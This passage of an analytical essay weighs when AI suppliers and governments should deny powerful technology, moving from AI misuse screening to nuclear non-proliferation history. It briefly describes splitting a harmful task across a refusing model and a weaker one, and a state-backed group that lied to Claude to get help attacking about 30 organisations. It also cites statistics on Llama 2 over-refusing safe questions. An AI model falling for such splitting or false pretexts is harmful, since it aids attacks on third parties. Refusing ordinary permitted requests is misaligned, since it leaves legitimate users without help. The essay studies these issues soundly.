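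On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Department in the case under the other law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude in military systems posed a national security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the judges had pointed to the unpredictability of AI models and the Department's distrust of the vendor at the hearing in May. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

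Whatever the court decides, Anthropic's terms did little to limit the Department. By September, the Department expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Forethought wants governments to have several suppliers so that none can secretly control the armed forces, but a government with several suppliers can also choose the one that imposes the fewest restrictions. To bind a government, a limit needs to be in law or in the contracts of every capable supplier.

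According to Amodei's statement, Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Those firms lost access for all purposes, even harmless ones, while the American military could have kept Claude for everything except the two excluded uses. Someone who trusts American institutions more than Chinese ones will find this difference reasonable, but the exclusions show that Anthropic did not think American institutions made every use safe.

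### When suppliers cannot see intentions

A government can study a rival state for decades and still misjudge its aims. An AI company knows far less about most of its customers. Even a good test for dangerous customers would mostly flag harmless ones, because very few people plan serious harm. Suppose 100 of a company's 10 million customers are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The test would flag 90 dangerous customers and about 100,000 harmless ones.

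Companies therefore often look at the request instead. Let m be the share of people making a certain request who would misuse the answer, H the extra harm each of them would do with it, and B the benefit to each legitimate user. Refusing everyone is worthwhile when

m × H > (1 − m) × B

If one person in 10,000 would misuse an answer, restricting it is justified only if the harm from that person is at least about 10,000 times the benefit to an ordinary user. Detailed help with making a virus more contagious could easily do that much harm, while help with debugging a website almost never would. Users' values matter only through the proportion who have bad intentions, so the company does not have to judge anyone individually. An answer also adds little harm if a textbook or an open-weight model would give the same help.

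Refusals mainly stop people who lack skill or patience, since others can divide a harmful project into parts that look innocent. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) how someone could give the harder, harmless-looking steps to a strong model that refuses dangerous requests, and the rest to a weaker model that does not. The combination could do harmful tasks, such as writing vulnerable code, much more reliably than either model alone.

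Refusals also hurt legitimate users. A nurse may need to know which doses are lethal, and a security engineer has to attack a system to test it. In *XSTest* (2023), Paul Röttger and colleagues gave language models 250 safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. Developers have since reduced such mistakes, but training cannot settle the harder cases, in which a criminal and a professional ask the same thing.

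Vetting customers reduces the risk of misuse but can't rule it out. If a company checks that its customers are working virologists, the share who would misuse an answer might fall from one in 10,000 to one in a million, and the company can safely tell them more. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, posted the letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone who would have passed almost any check of credentials. Vetting also favours people at well-known institutions, and it may shut out a self-taught security researcher or a small clinic in a poor country.

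The way people use a model can reveal their intentions even when they have lied about who they are. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group had told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic noticed the pattern of activity, investigated and closed the accounts, but by then the attackers had broken into a few of their targets. Watching for such patterns also means analysing what innocent customers type.

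In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access as it learns more, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. This gives defenders time to prepare, but everyone else has to wait, including people who might have benefited most. The delay can also be short. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse, but two graduate students published their own version of the largest model in August, about two and a half months before OpenAI released the original. They estimated that anyone could do the same for about $50,000. Training a frontier model now costs far too much for two students to repeat this, but a rival company or a thief could still end the delay early.

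### Denying adversaries, denying everyone and limiting use

Fear of losing control of superintelligence is a reason to deny it to everyone, including the government that proposes the ban. It supports denying AI to adversaries specifically only if the delay gives a more careful developer time to make its systems safe. Even then, a developer's carelessness is a better reason to restrict it than its ideology, so a reckless American company would be a more suitable target than a cautious Chinese one. American export controls on China apply by country, regardless of how careful a company is.

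The risk of a coup is mostly a reason to limit how AI is used and to divide control of it within a country. It can also justify keeping AI from a foreign dictator, but it is a reason against any denial that leaves one government or company far ahead of all the others. A supplier that doesn't know its customers' intentions has reason to limit dangerous abilities for anyone it hasn't vetted. This is a weak reason to exclude a whole country, because most people there want help with ordinary tasks such as homework and coding, as people do elsewhere.

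Some of these remedies conflict. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need an authority that could find and close data centres, and whoever ran it would hold great power. Giving several groups access to the strongest models would make a coup harder, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from. Governments could reduce both problems by creating an inspectorate that answered to several states and could stop a training run but never use the model. China and the United States would both have to let its inspectors in.

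## How weapons controls have chosen whom to deny

Governments have decided whom to deny dangerous technology since the 1940s, and their rules have relied on values less than their speeches suggest. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Denied parties | Ground | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949–94) | The Soviet bloc, China and other communist states | Political bloc | Members, unanimously |
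| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Members that had not tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 | A date | The treaty's text |
| Biological (1972) and Chemical (1993) Weapons Conventions | All members | The weapon itself | The treaties' texts |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Buyers that might use the goods to deliver weapons of mass destruction | The item, and the buyer's capabilities and aims | Each supplier government |
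| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Military buyers in states or regions that cause serious concern | Behaviour and circumstances | Each supplier government |

### CoCom and the communist bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, grew out of talks between the United States and its European allies in the late 1940s. It had no treaty and probably no written agreement. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), American economic power held it together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe.

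CoCom's members kept lists of arms, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a target country needed an exception, which any member government could block.

The choice of targets served a military strategy, though it looks ideological. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), NATO could not match the Soviet side's numbers of troops and conventional weapons, so it relied on trying to keep a lead in technology. American law required the president to consider a country's nuclear record and its relations with the United States, as well as whether it was communist. Yugoslavia was communist but had broken with Stalin in 1948, and CoCom did not treat it as a target.

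CoCom's treatment of China also changed far more than China's ideology did. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) traces the changes through archives in several countries. After the Korean War began, CoCom restricted China more tightly than the Soviet Union. It ended this difference in 1957, but in the late 1960s it brought back tighter restrictions on a list of 42 items to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. By March 1975 only computers remained on that list. Then American relations with Moscow collapsed, and in 1979 the United States began to favour China over the Soviet Union. The other members agreed to this after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. In 1982 Japan and the United States agreed to approve computers for China that were powerful enough to help with nuclear development.

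The Communist Party governed China throughout. It became less radical after Mao died in 1976, which may explain some of the change, but the timing suggests that China's usefulness against the Soviet Union mattered more.

Commercial interests also influenced these decisions. Britain, France and Japan wanted to sell computers to China, and each pressed the United States to allow it. The value of the exceptions that CoCom approved for all destinations rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The United States, which was reputed to be the strictest member, made about half of the requests for exceptions in 1978.

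### A cut-off date for nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as any country that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, including their allies. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them, and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities.

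In return, the treaty gives those members a right to peaceful nuclear technology. It also commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

The cut-off date has nothing to do with values. China was going through Mao's Cultural Revolution on that date, but it qualified because it had tested a bomb in October 1964. India was a democracy, but it did not test one until 1974 and so did not qualify. The negotiators could not take weapons from the five countries that already had them, so they tried to stop the list from growing. A date is also easy to apply, because nobody has to judge whether a government is responsible. But this also means that neither good behaviour nor aggression can change a country's nuclear status.

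Enforcement still involves judgement. The IAEA's board can report a country to the United Nations Security Council, where the same five nuclear powers have permanent seats and vetoes.

The NPT binds only countries that join, and a signature was a poor guide to a government's intentions. In 1991 the National Academies listed six countries of concern that had not signed: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Iran, Iraq and North Korea had signed but still caused concern. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have since joined, while North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

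Groups of exporting countries support the treaty by restricting sales of nuclear equipment. The best known is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its rules in 1978. The Soviet Union was a member while CoCom was restricting computer sales to it. The United States treated the same government as a partner in keeping nuclear weapons from others and as an adversary that should not have advanced electronics.

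### Bans on everyone

The biological and chemical weapons conventions make no exception for countries that already had the weapons. Members must destroy their stocks and may use dangerous germs and chemicals only for peaceful or protective purposes. A factory may use thiodiglycol to make ink, for example, but not mustard gas.

Equal rules were easier to agree on for biological weapons because the strongest countries had less to lose. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and still had its nuclear arsenal. The nuclear powers have never accepted a similar ban on nuclear weapons, which they rely on most.

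Equal rules don't guarantee compliance, either. The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. That convention has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

Suppliers also continued to choose between customers. The Australia Group, which had 20 member countries by 1990, restricts exports of chemicals that could go into weapons. At that time it named Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria as targets, according to the National Academies. Iran, which had suffered Iraqi chemical attacks in the 1980s, later joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and complained that the group's controls discriminated against the convention's members. Since 2000, the convention has itself barred members from selling certain chemicals to countries outside it. Any country can avoid this ban by joining, but a country on a supplier's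 private list may not know what it would have to change to be removed.

### Suppliers that judge their customers

Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its strictest category includes complete missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Under the MTCR guidelines, governments should have a strong presumption against selling these, whatever the buyer's purpose. For other items, governments consider the buyer's missile and space programmes, its aims, its assurances and the risk that terrorists could get the goods. The guidelines do not mention the buyer's form of government, and each selling government makes the final decision alone.

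That freedom lets governments make exceptions for friends and customers. The United States has supplied Britain with Trident missiles, which far exceed both limits. In July 2020 it began treating some large drones as if they belonged to the less sensitive category, partly to sell more of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

CoCom closed in March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it two years later, with Russia and several of its former allies among the founding members. The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) states that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. It also says that members should prevent military buyers from getting arms and sensitive technology when a state's behaviour, or the situation in its region, causes serious concern.

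American officials had Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea in mind, but the agreement did not require other members to share that view. Members agree on which goods to control, but each decides whether to sell them. Russia could therefore keep selling arms to Iran. A test based on behaviour gives a state a way to regain access, but it works badly when suppliers disagree about what counts as bad behaviour and none can stop another's sale.

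### Exceptions for Israel and India

Israel never joined the NPT and has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, but it probably had them by the late 1960s. President John F. Kennedy had pressed it hard to accept inspections of its reactor at Dimona. In 1969 Richard Nixon and Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Israel would not test or announce a weapon and the United States would stop pressing it to join the treaty. Bell et al. (2023) describe a wider American practice of trying to keep a country's arsenal small or hidden after failing to stop it from getting the bomb.

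India received a public exception to nuclear export controls. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under inspection, though they exempted the five recognised nuclear powers. In September 2008, at American urging, the group's 45 members unanimously waived this condition for India.

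India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and continue its pause in nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and the other eight reactors outside the deal. It could also run civilian reactors on imported uranium, which left more of its own for bombs.

American officials defended the waiver by pointing to India's democracy and its record of not passing nuclear technology to others. They also wanted a stronger India to balance China, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. Pakistan asked for similar terms and did not get them. Its much worse record was a good reason to treat it differently, since the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold uranium enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

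Even so, the waiver weakened the NPT's bargain. Brazil and South Africa had accepted full inspections and done without nuclear weapons in return for civilian trade, while India now had both the trade and the weapons. A government considering its own nuclear programme could conclude that the rules would eventually be relaxed for an important enough country.

### Conduct and character in the "rogue state" doctrine

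After the Cold War, American officials began to speak of a new group of adversaries. Anthony Lake, Bill Clinton's national security adviser, set out the doctrine in *Confronting Backlash States* (Foreign Affairs, 1994). He argued that some regimes were resisting a worldwide movement towards democracy, free markets and civilised conduct, and that the United States should contain and eventually transform them. He named Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya.

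Lake's case against these governments concerned both their conduct and their character. According to American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy*, a reference article, he accused them of aggression, repression and seeking weapons of mass destruction, but also of promoting radical ideologies and of a chronic inability to deal constructively with the outside world. A government can stop a weapons programme and let inspectors confirm it, but it is much harder to prove that it is no longer the kind of government that would want one.

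The five did not share an ideology either. Cuba was communist, Iran was a theocracy whose clerics detested communism, and Iraq, as the Hoover Institution notes, had little interest in Marxist doctrine.

In theory, a state had to do four things to be labelled "rogue": seek weapons of mass destruction, support terrorism, severely abuse its citizens and loudly criticise the United States. Criticism is not itself a danger to anyone. Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya did all four for at least part of the 1990s, but American Foreign Relations attributes Cuba's label solely to the influence of Cuban American voters and lobbyists. Washington did not label Syria a rogue state because it wanted Syrian help in Arab–Israeli peace talks, and it spared Pakistan because of close ties from the Cold War.

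The doctrine also made diplomacy harder. In October 1994, months after Lake's article, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its nuclear weapons programme in return for fuel and two reactors of a safer type. Many in Congress called this appeasement. In June 2000 the State Department replaced "rogue states" with "states of concern", partly because North Korea, Libya and Iran had met some American demands and complained that the label had not changed. George W. Bush's administration soon brought the old term back.

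Litwak, in *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy*, concludes that the American policy of labelling countries rogue states was politically selective, lumped very different countries together and made it harder to respond when one of them changed. America's main allies rejected the policy. *Rogue Rage*, a hostile review of the book in the Washington Examiner, replies that without such moral judgements American policy would be as cynical as France's, and that China's behaviour had grown worse under engagement. But a government can condemn what another state does without classing it permanently as a rogue. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and the United States took it off its list of terrorism sponsors in 2006, while Muammar Gaddafi still ruled as a dictator.

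### Enemies, friends and military reach

The stated reason for a policy may differ from the motive. In *Force or Friendship?* (2014), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig tested two explanations of why great powers oppose some nuclear programmes more than others. The first is that states oppose the bomb for their enemies and mind less when friends get it. The second is that a state able to send its forces against a country has a reason to oppose that country's programme, even if the two are friendly, because nuclear weapons would make an attack much riskier or rule it out. A state that could never have used force against the country loses much less, and may even help the programme.

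Kroenig compared both explanations with great-power policy from 1945 to 2000. Each had some support, but military reach performed significantly better.

The explanations often predict the same thing. When France helped Israel build the Dimona nuclear reactor in the late 1950s, the two were close partners and France had little prospect of using force against Israel. Cases involving friendly states within a supplier's military reach are more revealing, and the United States has had many such friends because its forces can reach almost every region.

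*Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) finds that the United States tried to slow, halt or reverse the nuclear programmes of friends and enemies alike, often regardless of their political or economic systems. American methods included treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action. Gavin argues that the United States did this to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom to act.

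In 1976, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened to reconsider the two countries' security ties. In 1988, the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor that could have supplied a weapons programme. Both governments were anti-communist and depended on American protection. The United States also pressed West Germany, a democracy and a NATO ally, to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

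The United States usually wanted to keep nuclear weapons from both friends and adversaries, so a country's values do not explain the policy very well. Friendship did affect how the United States applied pressure. Washington could threaten to withdraw protection from South Korea, while it used sanctions and bombs against Iraq. Friendship could also help a country that had already acquired nuclear weapons, as it helped Israel.

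Denial may even work better against friends, because they depend more on the country making the threats. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) that the threat of American sanctions deterred mainly countries that relied on the United States. Reviewers in a roundtable on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF were convinced by the evidence that sanctions had limited proliferation since the mid-1970s. In the inequality p × H > C + D, p would then be high for dependent allies and low for isolated enemies, even though the enemies may do more harm.

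Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, writes that this research has undermined the conventional account of the NPT as a grand bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear countries. Some countries gave up nuclear weapons because they liked the terms, and others because the United States left them little choice.

### The charge of a double standard

In May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices, and Pakistan soon followed. That autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the Indian tests in a Foreign Affairs article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He asked why nuclear deterrence should work in the West but not in India, and saw no reason why the bomb should make India dangerous if it made the five recognised powers safer.

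Singh also argued that the five had not kept their side of the bargain. They had carried out more than 2,000 tests before offering a test ban. In 1995 the members of the NPT extended it indefinitely without setting a date for disarmament, which he thought made the five arsenals permanent. China had helped Pakistan's nuclear programme without penalty. Most of the northern hemisphere and the Americas had nuclear weapons or the protection of an ally that did, while Africa and southern Asia had neither. He called this division nuclear apartheid.

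He said India would accept either disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone, and noted that it had joined the biological and chemical weapons conventions because they treated all countries alike. But he was defending a decision his own government had just made, and ten years later India accepted a waiver that gave it privileges other countries outside the NPT did not have.

In *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson criticized Western experts, both liberal and conservative, for assuming that their own countries are rational and disciplined while poorer countries are impulsive and fanatical. He identified four common arguments against letting poorer countries have the bomb: they cannot afford it, deterrence between them would be unstable, they lack the technical skill to keep it safe, and their governments are too immature.

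Gusterson (2006) argues in *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* that these worries also applied to the West, not that they were groundless. He observes that the United States spent 4% of its national income on its armed forces at the time of India's tests, compared with India's 2.8%, even though some two million Americans were homeless. Experts feared that India and Pakistan would have only minutes to react to a missile, whereas the superpowers had had half an hour. But the superpowers had that long only if the missiles were launched from each other's territory, and both had submarines that could fire from near the other's coast.

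On political maturity, he pointed out in a 2017 talk published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation that Britain, France and the United States had decided to build the bomb without public debate. Nixon once told congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later millions of people would be dead.

These comparisons are good evidence of bias in how experts talk, but they don't show that more nuclear states would be safe. India and Pakistan had fought three wars by 1998 and share a disputed border, so a Western expert could be prejudiced and still be right to worry. Gusterson himself concluded that every country should give up nuclear weapons, since any country might one day have an irrational leader.

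### Why a country might accept an unequal rule

A country without nuclear weapons can think the NPT unfair and still be better off with it. Without the treaty, its neighbours might build the bomb, and it would have to pay for its own arsenal or live with the threat. Thomas Graham, who led American efforts at the 1995 conference, and Douglas Shaw took this view. They wrote that the belief that more nuclear states would harm international security helped persuade members to extend the treaty (Graham and Shaw 1998).

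Simple arithmetic supports limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons. If n countries have them, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could fight a nuclear war. Five countries make 10 pairs, nine make 36 and 25 would make 300. Most pairs have no serious quarrel, so the danger would grow more slowly than these numbers, but each new arsenal would also raise the chances of an accident or a theft. The argument fails if newly armed countries would be so cautious that their weapons prevented more wars than they caused.

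The case for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weakest for the countries with most to fear. Sweden gained a good deal from the treaty because its neighbours Norway, Denmark and Finland also agreed not to build the bomb. India had fought China in 1962, and the treaty let China keep its weapons. If India had joined, it would have had to rely on other countries' protection or on Chinese restraint.

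Whether a country will accept unequal rules also depends on what it gets in return and whether it trusts the country that enforces them. Bell et al. argue that American non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective as the balance of power shifts, American politics becomes more polarised and other countries see the United States as less legitimate.

Amodei's entente strategy resembles the NPT in offering access to a technology in return for cooperation. But the nuclear powers promised to work towards giving up their weapons, whereas Amodei hopes democracies will stay ahead permanently, so a country outside the coalition would have to accept an inferior position with no promise that it would end.

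## What followed when feared states obtained nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s many American officials saw Mao Zedong's China much as people now see North Korea. They expected a fanatical government to acquire nuclear weapons, and they considered attacking before it could. They did not attack, and China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. It has now had nuclear weapons for 62 years, long enough to compare its conduct with those officials' fears.

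### What Americans feared from Mao

Mao's statements about nuclear weapons gave reason to worry about a Chinese bomb. In 1946 he told the American journalist Anna Louise Strong that the atom bomb was a "paper tiger". In Moscow in November 1957 he told other communist leaders that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity, but that the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. President Kennedy told reporters in August 1963 that China could become a greater danger than any the United States had faced since the Second World War.

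Outsiders could not tell from Mao's speeches whether he was a fanatic or was bluffing. He had no bomb at the time, and a leader without one has good reason to seem unafraid of it, because nuclear threats work only on people who fear them.

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered doing about China's nuclear programme between 1960 and 1964, including bombing and covert raids. According to the National Security Archive (2001), the research institute where Burr and Richelson worked, Kennedy's aides and CIA officials discussed preventive military action with senior Taiwanese officials. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action.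 Khrushchev showed no interest. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

A State Department study of October 1963 was much calmer. It found that a bomb would help China deter attacks on its territory, as the National Security Archive notes, but that China would remain far more vulnerable than the United States, even with intercontinental missiles. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes its forecast that the United States would face much the same problems as before: military probing, fairly small border wars and Chinese support for revolutions elsewhere. The study concluded that American policy did not need to change.

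Other analysts were less confident. B. F. Jaeger and M. Weiner, in a 1963 study that the Nautilus Institute has published, thought a Chinese bomb could put political pressure on the United States to limit its response in a conflict. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China, which tested its bomb a month later.

### What China did with the bomb

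On the day of the test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. No outsider can verify such a promise, but for decades China's forces were consistent with it. The arsenal was small, and the army normally stored warheads apart from the missiles, which suits a country planning to retaliate rather than strike first. This evidence has weakened as the arsenal has grown, reaching about 600 warheads in early 2025 according to an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

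The most dangerous moment came in 1969. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 of them. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, while China had a small number and no missile that could reach Moscow. More fighting followed, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. In October China's leaders left Beijing, fearing a surprise attack, and put their forces on alert. Border talks opened that month.

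Neither fanaticism nor deterrence alone explains the clash. The leader ambushed a superpower's troops, so he probably feared nuclear war less than he should have, but he also evacuated his capital, so he was not indifferent to losing half of humanity.

Before it first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, China had fought American forces in Korea, shelled islands held by Taiwan and gone to war with India. Afterwards it fought the Soviet Union in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it used no nuclear weapons in either conflict. Good Authority, a political science website, reports the optimists' view that China arguably became more satisfied with the existing order after it got the bomb. The bomb may not have been the cause, since China had also fallen out with the Soviet Union and wanted better relations with the United States, and Mao died in 1976.

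China probably did its most lasting nuclear harm by helping Pakistan's weapons program. It is widely believed to have given Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in the early 1980s. After 2003, inspectors found Chinese design documents in Libya, which had bought them from A. Q. Khan's network. By the time of the transfer to Pakistan, Mao was dead and the pragmatic Deng Xiaoping was in charge. China's apparent motive was rivalry with India, so a test for fanaticism would have missed this danger.

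### How much China's restraint proves

China's record disproves the strongest prediction, that Mao would start a nuclear war as soon as he could. It is weaker evidence against the more modest prediction that his government would pose a small risk of starting one each year. A government with a 1% annual risk would have a 54% chance of going 62 years without starting a nuclear war. With a 4.7% annual risk, the chance would be 5%. Most people would consider either risk intolerable, yet 62 years without nuclear war cannot rule out a 1% risk and only barely count against a 4.7% risk.

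The historical record is also subject to survivorship bias. A slightly different decision in Moscow could have led to a nuclear war between China and the Soviet Union in 1969. Fewer people would then be alive to study the question, and they would draw a very different lesson from the same leaders and weapons.

Even if luck played no part, China's record does not prove that Mao had better values than Americans thought. He may have held back only because the United States and the Soviet Union could both have destroyed his country. Officials who want to apply China's example to AI therefore need to ask whether anything would deter whoever acquires advanced AI from attacks that are harder to trace than a nuclear strike.

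Nuclear weapons are also of little use for controlling a population. China's nuclear weapons had little to do with the famine of the Great Leap Forward or the deaths in the Cultural Revolution. Advanced AI could be much more useful for repression, and the threat of foreign retaliation would do little to deter that use. China's nuclear restraint is therefore relevant to fears that it would use AI to conquer other countries, but it has almost no bearing on fears that it would use AI to repress its own people.

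### Waltz and Sagan on deterrence and organisations

The best-known debate about new nuclear states is between the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, who published a book together on the subject in 1995. According to Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, some scholars think more nuclear states would raise the risk of nuclear war and of terrorists getting a bomb, while others think nuclear weapons keep the peace by making war more destructive.

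Waltz argued that deterrence restrains almost any government. In an ordinary war, a ruler can hope to win with few losses, and may misjudge the odds. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, even a ruler who expects to destroy most of its weapons must worry that a few will survive and destroy his own cities. Even a ruler with poor judgement and bad values can see this danger and will care about it, because he wants to stay alive and in power. A small arsenal is therefore enough to deter if some of it would survive an attack. Waltz thought that rulers with radical ideologies had behaved much as this argument predicts.

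Sagan replied that governments do not make decisions the way a single careful person would. The armed forces that control the weapons have their own routines and interests. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it grows stronger, or resist expensive measures that would help their weapons survive a first strike. Complex systems also fail in ways nobody planned for.

Much of Sagan's evidence came from the United States. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw an intruder, probably a bear, climbing the fence. The guard shot at it and raised the alarm. Because of faulty wiring, a different alarm sounded at Volk Field in Wisconsin, and pilots there ran to aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

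China took comparable risks. In October 1966, it test-fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead about 900 kilometres across its own territory. Mao's Cultural Revolution had thrown much of the government into disorder by then, so ideology may have made some organisational failures more likely. But ideology played no part in the false alarm that a bear set off at Duluth.

If Waltz is right, the extra harm from a hostile recipient (H in the inequality for denial) is usually small, because fear of retaliation restrains good and bad rulers alike. Sagan's argument implies that H may be large even when the recipient is friendly. Both arguments make the recipient's values less important, although they support opposite policies. Values matter more when recipients are willing to die, as some members of a doomsday sect might be, because fear of retaliation does not restrain them.

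The two men also disagreed about the 1999 Kargil conflict, in which Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. Sagan blamed Pakistani generals who believed that their bomb would protect them from a large Indian response. Waltz pointed out that the fighting stayed limited. These accounts are compatible, since the weapons could have both encouraged the attack and kept India from invading Pakistan.

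### New nuclear states in the data

Few states have nuclear weapons, and they have never fought a nuclear war with each other. Researchers doing statistical work therefore mostly study "militarised disputes", in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, found that new nuclear states were significantly more likely to respond to a military challenge with one of their own, and that other states were more likely to respond in kind to challenges from them. Both effects reversed as states gained experience with the weapons. The Kargil conflict fits the early pattern, as does Stalin's approval of North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, less than a year after the first Soviet test. Stalin had other reasons to approve the invasion, though, including the communist victory in China.

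Horowitz's finding suggests that the years just after a country acquires a powerful technology are especially dangerous, whoever governs, and that the danger may ease as the country gains experience. But the countries with the most nuclear experience include the United States and Russia, which differ from newcomers in many other ways, so experience may not fully explain the pattern.

Some earlier research supported Waltz's side, estimating that two nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Estimates can become absurdly large when one group has hardly any wars, because there is then too little data to constrain them. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods they considered more suitable and found no significant difference between nuclear-armed pairs and other pairs in how often they fought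 wars or had smaller clashes.

This means Waltz's supporters cannot rely on the huge estimate, though it does not prove that nuclear deterrence fails. With so few nuclear pairs, a real effect could be too small to detect, and these pairs include some of the world's most bitter rivals.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, but not more war, when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. Their evidence suggested that this was because nuclear states became more ambitious and found more to quarrel about, rather than because the bomb let weak states attack stronger ones without fearing invasion. If AI had the same effect, a country's aims before it obtained the technology would be a poor guide to its aims afterwards.

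The period before a country gets the bomb is dangerous too. *Conventional Wisdom* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012) studied conflicts between 1945 and 2001 and found that other states became more likely to attack a country as it got closer to a nuclear weapon. The risk fell sharply once the country had one. Rivals apparently prefer to settle a dispute by force while they still can, so a policy that delays a weapon without stopping it could lengthen the most dangerous period.

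### Dictators who want the bomb

Most early studies found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that these studies missed a difference by treating all dictatorships alike. They separated one-man ("personalist") dictatorships from other kinds and found them substantially more likely to seek the bomb. Such rulers worry about foreign powers overthrowing them and have few colleagues who can object to a costly and risky programme.

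*When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) found that leaders who had once been rebels, like Mao, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, both personalist rulers, spent years on nuclear programmes without getting a bomb. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that both had weakened their states so badly that they struggled to manage complicated projects. Foreign suppliers' refusal to help may have hindered such rulers more than it would have hindered a well-run government, which could more easily have built the missing parts itself.

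Denying a technology to a state ruled by one man may therefore be more effective as well as more desirable. A competent one-party state is harder to stop from acquiring the technology, even if its intentions are less alarming.

### When a recipient's values change

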